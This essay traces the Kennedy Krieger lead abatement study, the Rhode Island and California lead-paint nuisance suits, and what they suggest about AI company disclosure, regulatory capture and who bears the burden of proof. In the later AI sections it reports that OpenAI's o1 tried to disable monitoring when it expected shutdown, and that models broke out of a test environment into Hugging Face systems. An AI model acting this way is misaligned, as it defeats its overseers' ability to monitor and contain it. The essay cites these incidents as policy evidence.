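In 1993 the EPA awarded a $200,000 contract to the Kennedy Krieger Institute, a children's treatment and research center affiliated with Johns Hopkins University, to find out whether repairs cheaper than full abatement would be enough. The institute was to compare how well each kept down lead dust and, in turn, lead in children's blood. Landlords who could not afford full abatement were abandoning their houses, as Cathell (2001) explained in *Ericka Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute, Inc*, the opinion of Maryland's highest court on the study.

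The design called for five groups of 25 houses. Three groups had lead paint and received one of three levels of repair:

- Level I cost up to $1,650. Workers scraped and repainted peeling surfaces, capped the window wells and vacuumed up dust.
- Level II cost up to $3,500. Workers also made the floors smoother and treated the windows and doors so that painted surfaces rubbed less.
- Level III cost up to $6,000 or $7,000, and added new windows.

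The fourth group was older houses that had supposedly already been fully abated, and the fifth was houses built after 1980. The researchers planned to test dust and children's blood repeatedly for two years. They looked for families who had a child between five months and four years old and did not plan to move. They also encouraged landlords to rent to such families and helped the landlords get public grants and loans for the repairs. Kovarik, reviewing *Lead Wars* for environmental journalists in 2013, puts the number of participants at 108.

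The consent form told parents that the repairs were not expected to remove all exposure to lead. It did not clearly tell them that lead might build up in their child's blood, or that the researchers would use that blood to judge how well the repairs had worked.

Ericka Grimes was nine months old when her mother signed the form in March 1993. The day before, the institute had collected dust samples that later showed "hot spots" of lead in their home. In April, Ericka's blood lead was no more than 9 micrograms per deciliter, just under the Centers for Disease Control's level of concern at the time, which was 10. By September it was 32. The institute wrote to her mother about that result within two weeks, but did not tell her about the hot spots until December, nine months after taking the samples.

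The other child whose case reached the court lived in a house with level II repairs. Epstein writes that the contractor had noticed hot spots there and recorded them on forms that went to the researchers. The hot spots were left unrepaired because of the cost limit, and nobody told the boy's mother about them. Six months later his blood lead had nearly quadrupled from 6 micrograms.

The results for the whole group were mixed at best. Kovarik reports that lead levels fell in some children who started with high levels, but none dropped below 10. Epstein compared the institute's reports and found that levels I and II left about as much dust as there had been in scores of homes where children were poisoned in the 1980s, and sometimes more.

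### Why the judges thought of Tuskegee

The two mothers sued for negligence. The trial court dismissed both cases, ruling that the institute owed the children no legal duty. In August 2001 Maryland's highest court reversed those rulings and sent the cases back. It held that such research normally creates a duty, either because of the relationship between researcher and subject or because the consent form is a contract.

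The court went further than it had to and declared that parents may not consent to research that needlessly puts a healthy child at risk and isn't meant to treat that child. One judge agreed with the result but did not join the reasoning.

Cathell wrote that the Baltimore project "differs in large degree from, but presents similar problems as" the Tuskegee study and several others, including experiments at Buchenwald. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, government researchers watched syphilis progress in poor Black men and did not tell them that penicillin could treat it. The judges compared the Baltimore children to canaries in a mine. They saw the same pattern as in the earlier studies, with researchers using vulnerable people who did not know what the researchers knew.

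The judges were also angry with the Johns Hopkins board that had reviewed the study's ethics, because they thought it had helped the researchers get around rules it was supposed to enforce. Federal rules restricted research on healthy children who would not benefit from it. In 1992 the board had suggested describing the children in the modern houses as benefiting by learning whether safe housing alone was enough to keep their blood lead acceptable.

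The ruling "shocked the research establishment", Hoffmann and Rothenberg wrote in *Whose Duty Is It Anyway?*, a law article on the case. It came early in the litigation, before any jury had heard the evidence. The judges called the record sparse and allowed that the trial courts might find no damages. The holding on duty is solid, but the court's account of the researchers' conduct was provisional, and no trial tested it in these two cases. The mothers settled for undisclosed sums.

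Parents of 25 more children filed a class action in 2011. In September 2017 a Maryland appeal court held that the researchers had also owed a duty to the sibling of a girl in the study (Lexis Legal News, *Researchers Had Duty Of Care In Lead Abatement Study*, 2017). The state's highest court later ruled 4–3 that the institute owed a duty of care to a woman poisoned during the study (Lexis Legal News, *Split Maryland High Court*).

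### What the researchers could say for themselves

The two lead researchers had spent years trying to help poisoned children. In the 1950s J. Julian Chisolm went door to door testing children in Baltimore's slums, and he later helped develop the injections that draw lead out of the body. His younger colleague Mark Farfel was troubled that hospitals treated sick children very well while hardly anyone worked to prevent the poisoning. Nearly half the children in Baltimore's lead-painted slum housing already had too much lead in their blood. Chisolm and Farfel believed that no government would require full abatement, that landlords would abandon their buildings if one did, and that a partly repaired house was better for a family than an unrepaired one. Many public health experts and ethicists defended the study on similar grounds.

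Markowitz and Rosner are torn. They think Chisolm and Farfel had "some justification" for their view of the politics, and they find the comparison with Tuskegee too simple. They blame a profession that had lost its ambition and a country that had settled for half measures. But they also regret that the two researchers, faced with a government that would not pay, chose to "do another study".

Epstein is harsher, and she is more convincing on one important point. In the decade before the Baltimore study, the same scientists had tried repairs much like levels I and II in the homes of children with fairly high lead levels. Within a year some of those children needed hospital treatment. In 1984 one of the scientists wrote that more permanent changes, such as replacing decayed windows, might work better. Epstein complains that readers of *Lead Wars* would not learn this, because Markowitz and Rosner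 repeat without comment the researchers' description of their method as "a new approach". The earlier children had started out with more lead, so their results did not prove that the cheap repairs would fail in Baltimore, but they were a strong reason to warn the parents. The argument that some repair is better than none may justify comparing cheap methods, but it can't justify keeping quiet about hot spots, since telling a mother about them would have taken almost no effort.

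Epstein had written that all the children had low blood lead when they joined the study. Markowitz and Rosner replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the researchers took the first samples after the children had moved in, and that most of these already showed elevated lead. Epstein answered that the group averages ranged from 9 to 14 micrograms, which was borderline by the standard of the 1990s. Both descriptions fit those averages, depending on whether one uses the old threshold of 10 or the CDC's newer one of 5. The historians were right to correct her claim that lead dust drifts off walls even under fresh paint, and she conceded the point.

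Epstein and the historians also disagreed about the cost. The historians noted that other estimates for removing all the lead were at least ten times higher than $33 billion. Epstein replied that the $330 billion figure covered all 64 million homes with any lead paint, of which only about 7 million had both extensive damage and too much lead dust. At $7,000 a house, $33 billion would have paid for level III repairs in nearly 5 million homes. Epstein's answer is good, but it implies that the affordable version of the plan was itself a partial abatement.

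### Rhode Island: whose paint is it now?

With Congress unwilling to pay, states and cities tried to make the paint companies pay. They relied on public nuisance, a legal claim that a defendant has unreasonably interfered with a right shared by the public. English courts used it in the Middle Ages against people who blocked roads or fouled the water. It appealed to governments because hardly anyone can tell, after decades of repainting, which company's lead is on which wall, and the judges who let these claims go to trial did not require proof of that.

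Rhode Island sued eight manufacturers and the LIA in 1999. The first trial ended with a deadlocked jury. Before the second, the state dropped its claims of negligence and misrepresentation, leaving public nuisance as the main claim. Rosner and Markowitz each testified for six days, mostly under cross-examination, while the jury looked at the companies' own papers. In February 2006 the jury found that the "cumulative presence" of lead pigment in the state's buildings was a public nuisance, and that National Lead (by then NL Industries), Sherwin-Williams and Millennium Holdings had to clean it up. It was the first such verdict against lead pigment makers in the country. Estimates of the cleanup cost ranged from $1 billion to $4 billion.

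The Rhode Island Supreme Court unanimously threw out the state's case in July 2008. Williams, Suttell and colleagues wrote in *State of Rhode Island v. Lead Industries Association, Inc* that a public nuisance requires an unreasonable interference with a public right, by someone who controlled the thing causing the harm when the harm occurred. The state must also prove that the defendant caused the interference.

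The case failed on two of these requirements. The judges defined a public right as a right to something everyone shares, like air, water or a public road. Polluting a stream violates a public right if it kills fish that anyone may catch, but not if it only stops a hundred landowners from using the water. On this view, a child's lead poisoning at home is a private injury, even when thousands of children are poisoned. The companies also had no control over the paint, because they had sold the pigment decades earlier. The judges added that the legislature had already made landlords responsible for keeping their properties safe.

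The court ruled that the trial judge should have dismissed the claim at the outset. At that stage a court assumes that everything the state alleges is true, so the ruling did not reject the historians' evidence. The companies would have won even if every document meant what Markowitz and Rosner thought it meant.

### California: what did the companies tell people to do with it?

The California suit began in 2000 and eventually covered ten cities and counties. Both historians testified for several days, as Columbia News reported in *Exposing the Hazards of Lead Poisoning*. After a 2013 trial without a jury, the judge ordered NL, Sherwin-Williams and ConAgra to pay $1.15 billion into an abatement fund. ConAgra was the successor to Fuller, a West Coast paint maker.

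The California Court of Appeal upheld most of this in *The People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017). In California, a company is liable if it knowingly created or helped to create a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right, even if it does not control the paint today. Making lead paint or failing to warn about it is not enough. The governments had to prove that each company had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while actually knowing that this was dangerous. This required evidence that the company must have known of the danger, not just that it should have known.

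The judges refused to take the expert witnesses' conclusions on trust and examined the documents behind them. To decide what the companies had known, they relied heavily on a congressional hearing in May 1910 about a bill to put a skull and crossbones label on white lead. The bill's sponsor described lead particles coming loose from doors and window sills. A lawyer for most of the leading paint makers attended and objected that the label would "create a fear on the part of the consumer". The judges also relied on Henry Gardner's 1914 speech about lead dust and the warnings about children that the LIA passed to its members in the 1930s. Sherwin-Williams had also printed in its magazine in 1900 that white lead was "a deadly cumulative poison" and tended to crumble from the surface.

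This is good evidence that the companies knew lead dust was poisonous, but weaker evidence that they were thinking about children before 1930. The judges inferred that they were, reasoning that a danger to adults in a painted room must be at least as great for a child. They were also reviewing the trial judge's findings deferentially, asking whether the evidence could support them even if another judge might have read it differently.

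The advertisements fared worse. The governments had submitted hundreds, and the judges set many of them aside because they were for outdoor paint, promoted only a brand, or advertised paint that nobody had shown to contain lead. When one expert claimed that all of Fuller's advertisements were for leaded paint, the judges disregarded the testimony because the same expert had acknowledged that Fuller also sold paint without lead. What survived was more specific:

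- Fuller had distributed a 1931 brochure with directions for using its lead paint indoors.
- National Lead had published the children's book in which the Dutch Boy paints a playroom, and a 1950 handbook recommending white lead for interiors.
- Sherwin-Williams had run advertisements in 1904 for "inside" use, and from 1937 to 1941 had helped fund an LIA campaign to get lumber, window and door makers to recommend lead paint.

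The LIA campaign mattered most for causation. The association reported that manufacturers would attach 20 million labels to windows and doors, the surfaces that shed the most dust. The labels would recommend white lead or high-grade paint. Under California law, even "a very minor force" counts as a cause if it actually contributed to the harm, and the judges thought some people must have followed the advice. They also accepted the LIA's claim that the campaign had worked, although the association was reporting to its own members and may have had reason to overstate its success.

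The judges did not apply this reasoning to houses built after 1950, because they found no evidence that the companies had promoted lead paint for interiors after that year. They removed those houses, which were most of the houses in the original order, and told the trial court to recalculate the fund.

In its petition to the US Supreme Court, Sherwin-Williams (2018) objected that California was punishing it for truthfully promoting a lawful product. It also complained of having to repair millions of homes without evidence that its paint was in any of them, or that anyone had relied on its advertisements. The California judges had already answered the first objection, reasoning that recommending a paint for bedrooms implies that it is safe there and that the Constitution does not protect misleading advertising. The second complaint is stronger, especially for Sherwin-Williams, because each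 of the three companies was liable for the whole fund and the evidence of indoor promotion was weakest for Sherwin-Williams.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 2019 the companies settled for $305 million, according to Santa Clara County Counsel's *Holding Corporations Accountable*. That was about a quarter of the original award, though that award had covered many more houses. ConAgra could not pass its share on to its insurers. In 2022 another California appeals court held that state law bars insurance for willful acts, and that promoting lead paint for interiors while knowing the danger was such an act.

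### The same papers under two laws

Both courts had the minutes of the LIA's December 1930 board meeting, where the directors discussed children poisoned by chewing paint. The Rhode Island judges read the minutes as showing "emerging knowledge" and some doubt about the size of the problem, then decided the case on other grounds. In California, the newspaper story discussed at that meeting helped prove that the companies must have known. The outcomes differed mainly because Rhode Island's judges asked who controlled the paint when a child swallowed it, usually a landlord, while California's asked what the companies had done when they were selling it.

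California's ruling departed from those of appeal courts in every other jurisdiction that had considered the issue, according to Mondaq's *CA Appellate Court Upholds Most Significant Portions of $1.15B Abatement Judgment*. The Rhode Island rule works well for a factory, whose owner can stop the smoke, but when applied to lead paint it leaves landlords and taxpayers with the bill, however badly the manufacturer behaved.

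Much of the evidence of what the California companies knew was public, including a hearing in Congress and a printed speech, so they did not lose because they had kept a secret. This openness helped the governments, because a leading paint maker could hardly claim to have missed what its own industry was discussing in public.

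## What the lead and vinyl chloride histories can show about AI companies

Neither *Deceit and Denial* nor *Lead Wars* is about AI, and writers on AI seldom seem to draw on them. People looking for a precedent for how AI companies might behave usually choose tobacco, and sometimes oil companies and climate change. Lead appears as one item in longer lists. *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025) names tobacco, asbestos, opioids, leaded gasoline, oil spills and PFAS (a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals) as past harms from companies selling new technologies, a list that doesn't include lead paint.

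In 1930, more than twenty years before the tobacco companies organized, Wormser proposed investigating "each alleged case" of childhood lead poisoning. The lead paint history therefore starts earlier than the account in *Regulation Works* (2026), a blog post that describes manufactured doubt as a strategy that cigarette makers developed and that leaded gasoline producers and fossil fuel companies later used.

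Vinyl chloride may be a better precedent for AI than tobacco, because most people who want to regulate AI also hope to keep using it. The surest way to end the harm from cigarettes is for people to stop smoking. But PVC, the plastic made from vinyl chloride gas, was useful, and its makers kept selling more of it after OSHA made them contain the gas.

### What the companies know and what they publish

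The best evidence against the vinyl chloride companies is that they had Maltoni's results for months without telling the government. A similar case against an AI company would need an internal finding about a hazard and proof that the company withheld it from people who needed it.

The internal documents that critics cite come mostly from social media companies. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) discusses Meta alongside asbestos companies and Exxon, which also learned of harm early and kept quiet. Meta's own research found that "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5 percent of what teenagers with body image problems saw, against 3.3 percent for other teenagers. Four Meta employees have also given Congress documents to support their allegation that the company deleted evidence of harm to children using its virtual reality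 products, and that its lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about those children. Meta replies that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy. Neither the research finding nor the alleged deletions involved chatbots.

Less evidence is available about the makers of chatbots. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* sets out claims that plaintiffs can bring, including that developers knew their chatbots could cause mental anguish, especially to minors, and marketed them as suitable for children without disclosing the risk. These allegations don't establish what a company knew. In New York City's lead case, seven years of litigation produced the roomful of documents that Markowitz and Rosner were asked to read. An Oakland jury decided a prominent case about OpenAI in May 2026, but as Fortune (2026) pointed out, the question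 was whether Elon Musk had been wronged. The verdict doesn't show whether OpenAI hid a hazard from its users.

Some hazards of chatbots are already public. The Capitol Forum's *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* cites a study that found leading chatbots were so agreeable that they sometimes affirmed violence and self-harm, and that people preferred the agreeable ones. A developer that failed to warn customers about this would be doing what the lead companies did before 1928, when medical journals had reported the danger but the companies' advertisements didn't mention it.

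The fullest official use of such precedents is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most capable AI models. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recount how tobacco and oil companies publicly questioned harms that their own researchers had confirmed. They conclude that AI developers know the most about their models' risks, and that policymakers and outside experts should be able to see and check what the developers find.

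But they also say that AI companies' motives may be different, and they cite awkward test results that the companies themselves published. OpenAI reported that its o1 model tried to disable monitoring 5 percent of the time in tests where it expected to be monitored and shut down. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out the need for them.

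Wormser never published anything like this. Dow is the closest match in the chemical record, because it eventually published its own unwelcome animal results. The analogy with concealment is weak for the severe risks that AI developers discuss openly. It could still hold for results they haven't published, which outsiders can't judge.

### Disclosure or diversion?

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), who heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, gives a less generous explanation for the warnings. Kayser-Bril argues that older industries answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI executives talk about future catastrophe. This talk makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

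Kayser-Bril points out that Musk and other executives called in March 2023 for a moratorium on new language models, and that none of them observed it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. She then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States, and a few months later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

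The sequence suggests that the warnings caused the retreat but can't show that they did, and Kayser-Bril is guessing at what the executives intended. The claim that tech companies ask for more research except when the subject is AI also has a problem, because *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several demands for more evidence about AI. Representative Zoe Lofgren and others objected to SB 1047, saying there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new kind of regulation until people understood what risk AI added to that of existing computer systems.

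So some people, including AI investors, responded to a bill about catastrophic risks with the old demand for proof. If talk of catastrophe was a plan to avoid regulation, it worked badly in California. More likely, different parts of the industry wanted different things, as the plastics manufacturers and their trade association did.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute makes a version of the diversion argument that is easier to check. She says OpenAI's calls for regulation always come with a limit, such as applying only to artificial general intelligence or to models above some threshold, that excludes everything the company already sells. One could compare a company's calls for regulation with the positions it takes on actual bills.

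A warning can be true and still serve the company that gives it. The Lead Industries Association's 1973 television spot correctly told parents that lead could kill, then blamed the cravings of poor children. Dow's sticker that year, about a product it was selling, gave customers a number to aim for in their own plants.

By that standard, some AI disclosures are real. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes how, during one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the European Commission's AI Office. The company might have found it hard to keep the incident quiet once another firm's systems were involved, but the disclosure was specific and embarrassing, and regulators could use it. The claim in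 an open letter that AI could end civilization may be just as sincere, but regulators can't learn much from it about any particular product.

Kayser-Bril's claims about social media are better supported. At a March 2026 trial, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. *Olivier Sylvain Wants to Reclaim the Internet from Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that juries in New Mexico and California found Meta and Google liable that month for harm to young users.

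### Who holds the evidence

Doctors in Baltimore and Toronto didn't need National Lead's help to discover that paint was poisoning children. Researchers can likewise test a released chatbot's behavior on their own. It is harder for them to study what happens to its users over months or years, because the company holds the records of their conversations. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index of major AI developers' openness, in which the average score was 31 percent for how they reduced risks and 15 percent for their models' effects once in use.

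Employees can't easily fill the gap. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that scientists at tech companies generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish, which has much the same effect as the secrecy agreements that covered Maltoni's data. Working with outside academics doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. When Meta and a group of academics studied the platform's effects on the 2020 election, the company took 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study and revealed them only later. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters on factories only while someone measures the pollution.

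Richard Doll did not disclose who had paid for his vinyl chloride review. Similarly, Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a 2024 article calling for "science- and evidence-based AI policy" had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. But two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, later worked on the California report, which favored more openness than AI companies were practicing.

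Future historians of AI may also find less in the files than Markowitz and Rosner did. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later be used against them in court. *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor 2026) uses the word "eavescasting" for memos written with future discovery in mind. (INDRA is a research tool, built on Anthropic's Claude, that searches ToxicDocs and similar archives.) Someone at the MCA was already worrying in 1973 about how a legal memo would look. People at AI companies have had fifty more years to learn the same caution, so the lack of a damning memo would prove less today.

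A company can also avoid concealment, in the strict sense, by never running the test. The allegation about Meta's lawyers, if true, is important for this reason. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues would require developers to assess their models' risks and report what they find.

### Counting capture

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often news stories report AI companies and governments using methods that can lead to capture. They drew up a list of 27 such methods. Some are familiar, such as lobbying, bribery and officials taking industry jobs. Others are much broader, such as hyping a technology or complaining that rules are unfair.

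They then coded 100 articles. Seventy-five were Reuters stories from around the time of four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The other 25 came from a private forum where researchers shared news. Two people separately noted which methods each article described, then settled their differences by discussion. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles had none.

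The total is less certain than it looks. Before they discussed their results, the two readers had marked exactly the same methods in 21 articles and no methods in common in 35. Researchers often settle such disagreements by discussion, but a different pair of readers might well have reached a different total. The total also depended on the choice of articles, since lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles and 3 percent of the Reuters ones.

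The broad definition is a bigger problem. Two of the most common entries were companies disregarding existing laws and companies misinterpreting them, but a company can break copyright law without capturing the copyright office. A company can also claim that regulation stifles innovation, the most common justification in the articles, without any official listening. A news story can show that a meeting took place or that a minister repeated a company's phrase, but it usually can't show that the rule would otherwise have been different. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or how it affects the rules.

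Researchers can also study what companies send to regulators. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,664 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses offered less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. They found little sign that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information.

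This is a useful corrective, but the study left out reports attached to comments, where a company might make its technical arguments. The lead and vinyl chloride industries also dealt with officials directly.

Better evidence might look like the record of the EPA's vinyl chloride reassessment, where a reader can compare a draft with the manufacturers' objection and the agency's change. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a promising place to look for similar evidence. Industry took part in the drafting, and according to Birhane and colleagues, officials weakened the code at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. To call that capture, someone would still have to trace the edits to companies' requests and consider whether the officials had good reasons of their own.

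### Slow harm

*Lead Wars* is largely about harm that continued long after the product was sold. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay comparing AI with PFAS, argues that some harm from AI will build up in a similar way. A hiring system that ranks certain candidates a little lower every time could do as much damage as one that rejects them outright, but it would be harder to notice, and hardly any of those candidates could prove that it had happened to them.

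Vinyl chloride's link to angiosarcoma was easier to detect because the cancer is so rare that three cases at one plant were enough to implicate the gas. The hiring example is more like the brain cancer dispute, where researchers had to argue over a modest excess of a disease that also has other causes. If AI's harms are mostly of this kind, they could go unproven for years even if companies hide nothing.

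In other ways, the comparison with chemicals fails. The essay notes that minor changes to a model can change its safety, whereas the physics of radiation stays the same, and that limits on systems that produce text raise questions of free expression. Developers can also withdraw or repair a model running on their own computers, which nobody could do with paint already on a nursery wall.

Rhode Island's public nuisance claim failed partly because the lead companies no longer controlled the paint when it caused harm. A developer that runs its own chatbot still controls it, so that part of a claim would be easier to prove. The argument would be weaker if the developer had released the model for other people to run, since its control would then be more like the lead companies' control over pigment they had sold long ago.

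### Who should have to prove what

When harm is slow to appear, it matters a great deal whether regulators have to wait for proof. Casper and colleagues argue that demands for more evidence delayed action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and could delay action on AI too. They print three quotations and invite readers to guess which is about AI. The similarity between the quotations proves little, because an honest skeptic and a paid one can use the same words. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a single group.

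There is a reasonable case for putting the burden of proof on those who want regulation. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Casper and colleagues, say that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. Rules based on a bad guess may protect nobody, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that burdensome rules can favor established companies over start-ups. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues on grounds of freedom and equal justice that the law must not try to keep pace with technology, however fast it changes.

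The two histories support this side more than one might expect. Regulators acted late on lead and vinyl chloride, but they had evidence of injury in children, workers or laboratory animals. Nobody has similar evidence for human extinction from AI. The closest evidence comes from experiments like OpenAI's with o1, and a skeptic can object that the conditions were too far from ordinary use, as companies could object to the huge dose in Viola's rat study. Maltoni answered that objection by testing lower doses. The equivalent for AI would be testing models in conditions closer to ordinary use and studying incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

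The skeptics' argument is much weaker against rules that only require companies to find things out and report them, because it makes no sense to reject such a rule for lack of the information it would provide. Casper and colleagues distinguish limits on what developers may do with AI, where thin evidence can be a reason to wait, from rules about how developers work. They list 15 measures of the second kind, including registering powerful models, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They are a little too quick to treat the burden as paperwork, since they admit that the reports could lead to lawsuits or stricter rules. Reports also can't show how often an unprecedented disaster happens.

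Strine would go much further. He leans toward making companies strictly liable at first for harm their AI causes, so an injured person would not have to prove carelessness. He also thinks companies should have to show from experience that their AI is safer and more reliable than human judgment alone. This requirement is close to the rule that *Deceit and Denial* raised for new chemicals, but it is hard to meet in practice because there is no experience with a new system until somebody uses it.

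Ramakrishnan observes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that there is currently little regulation of the most advanced AI before its release, so governing it falls largely to tort law. Under tort law, someone usually has to be hurt first and then sue to see the company's files.
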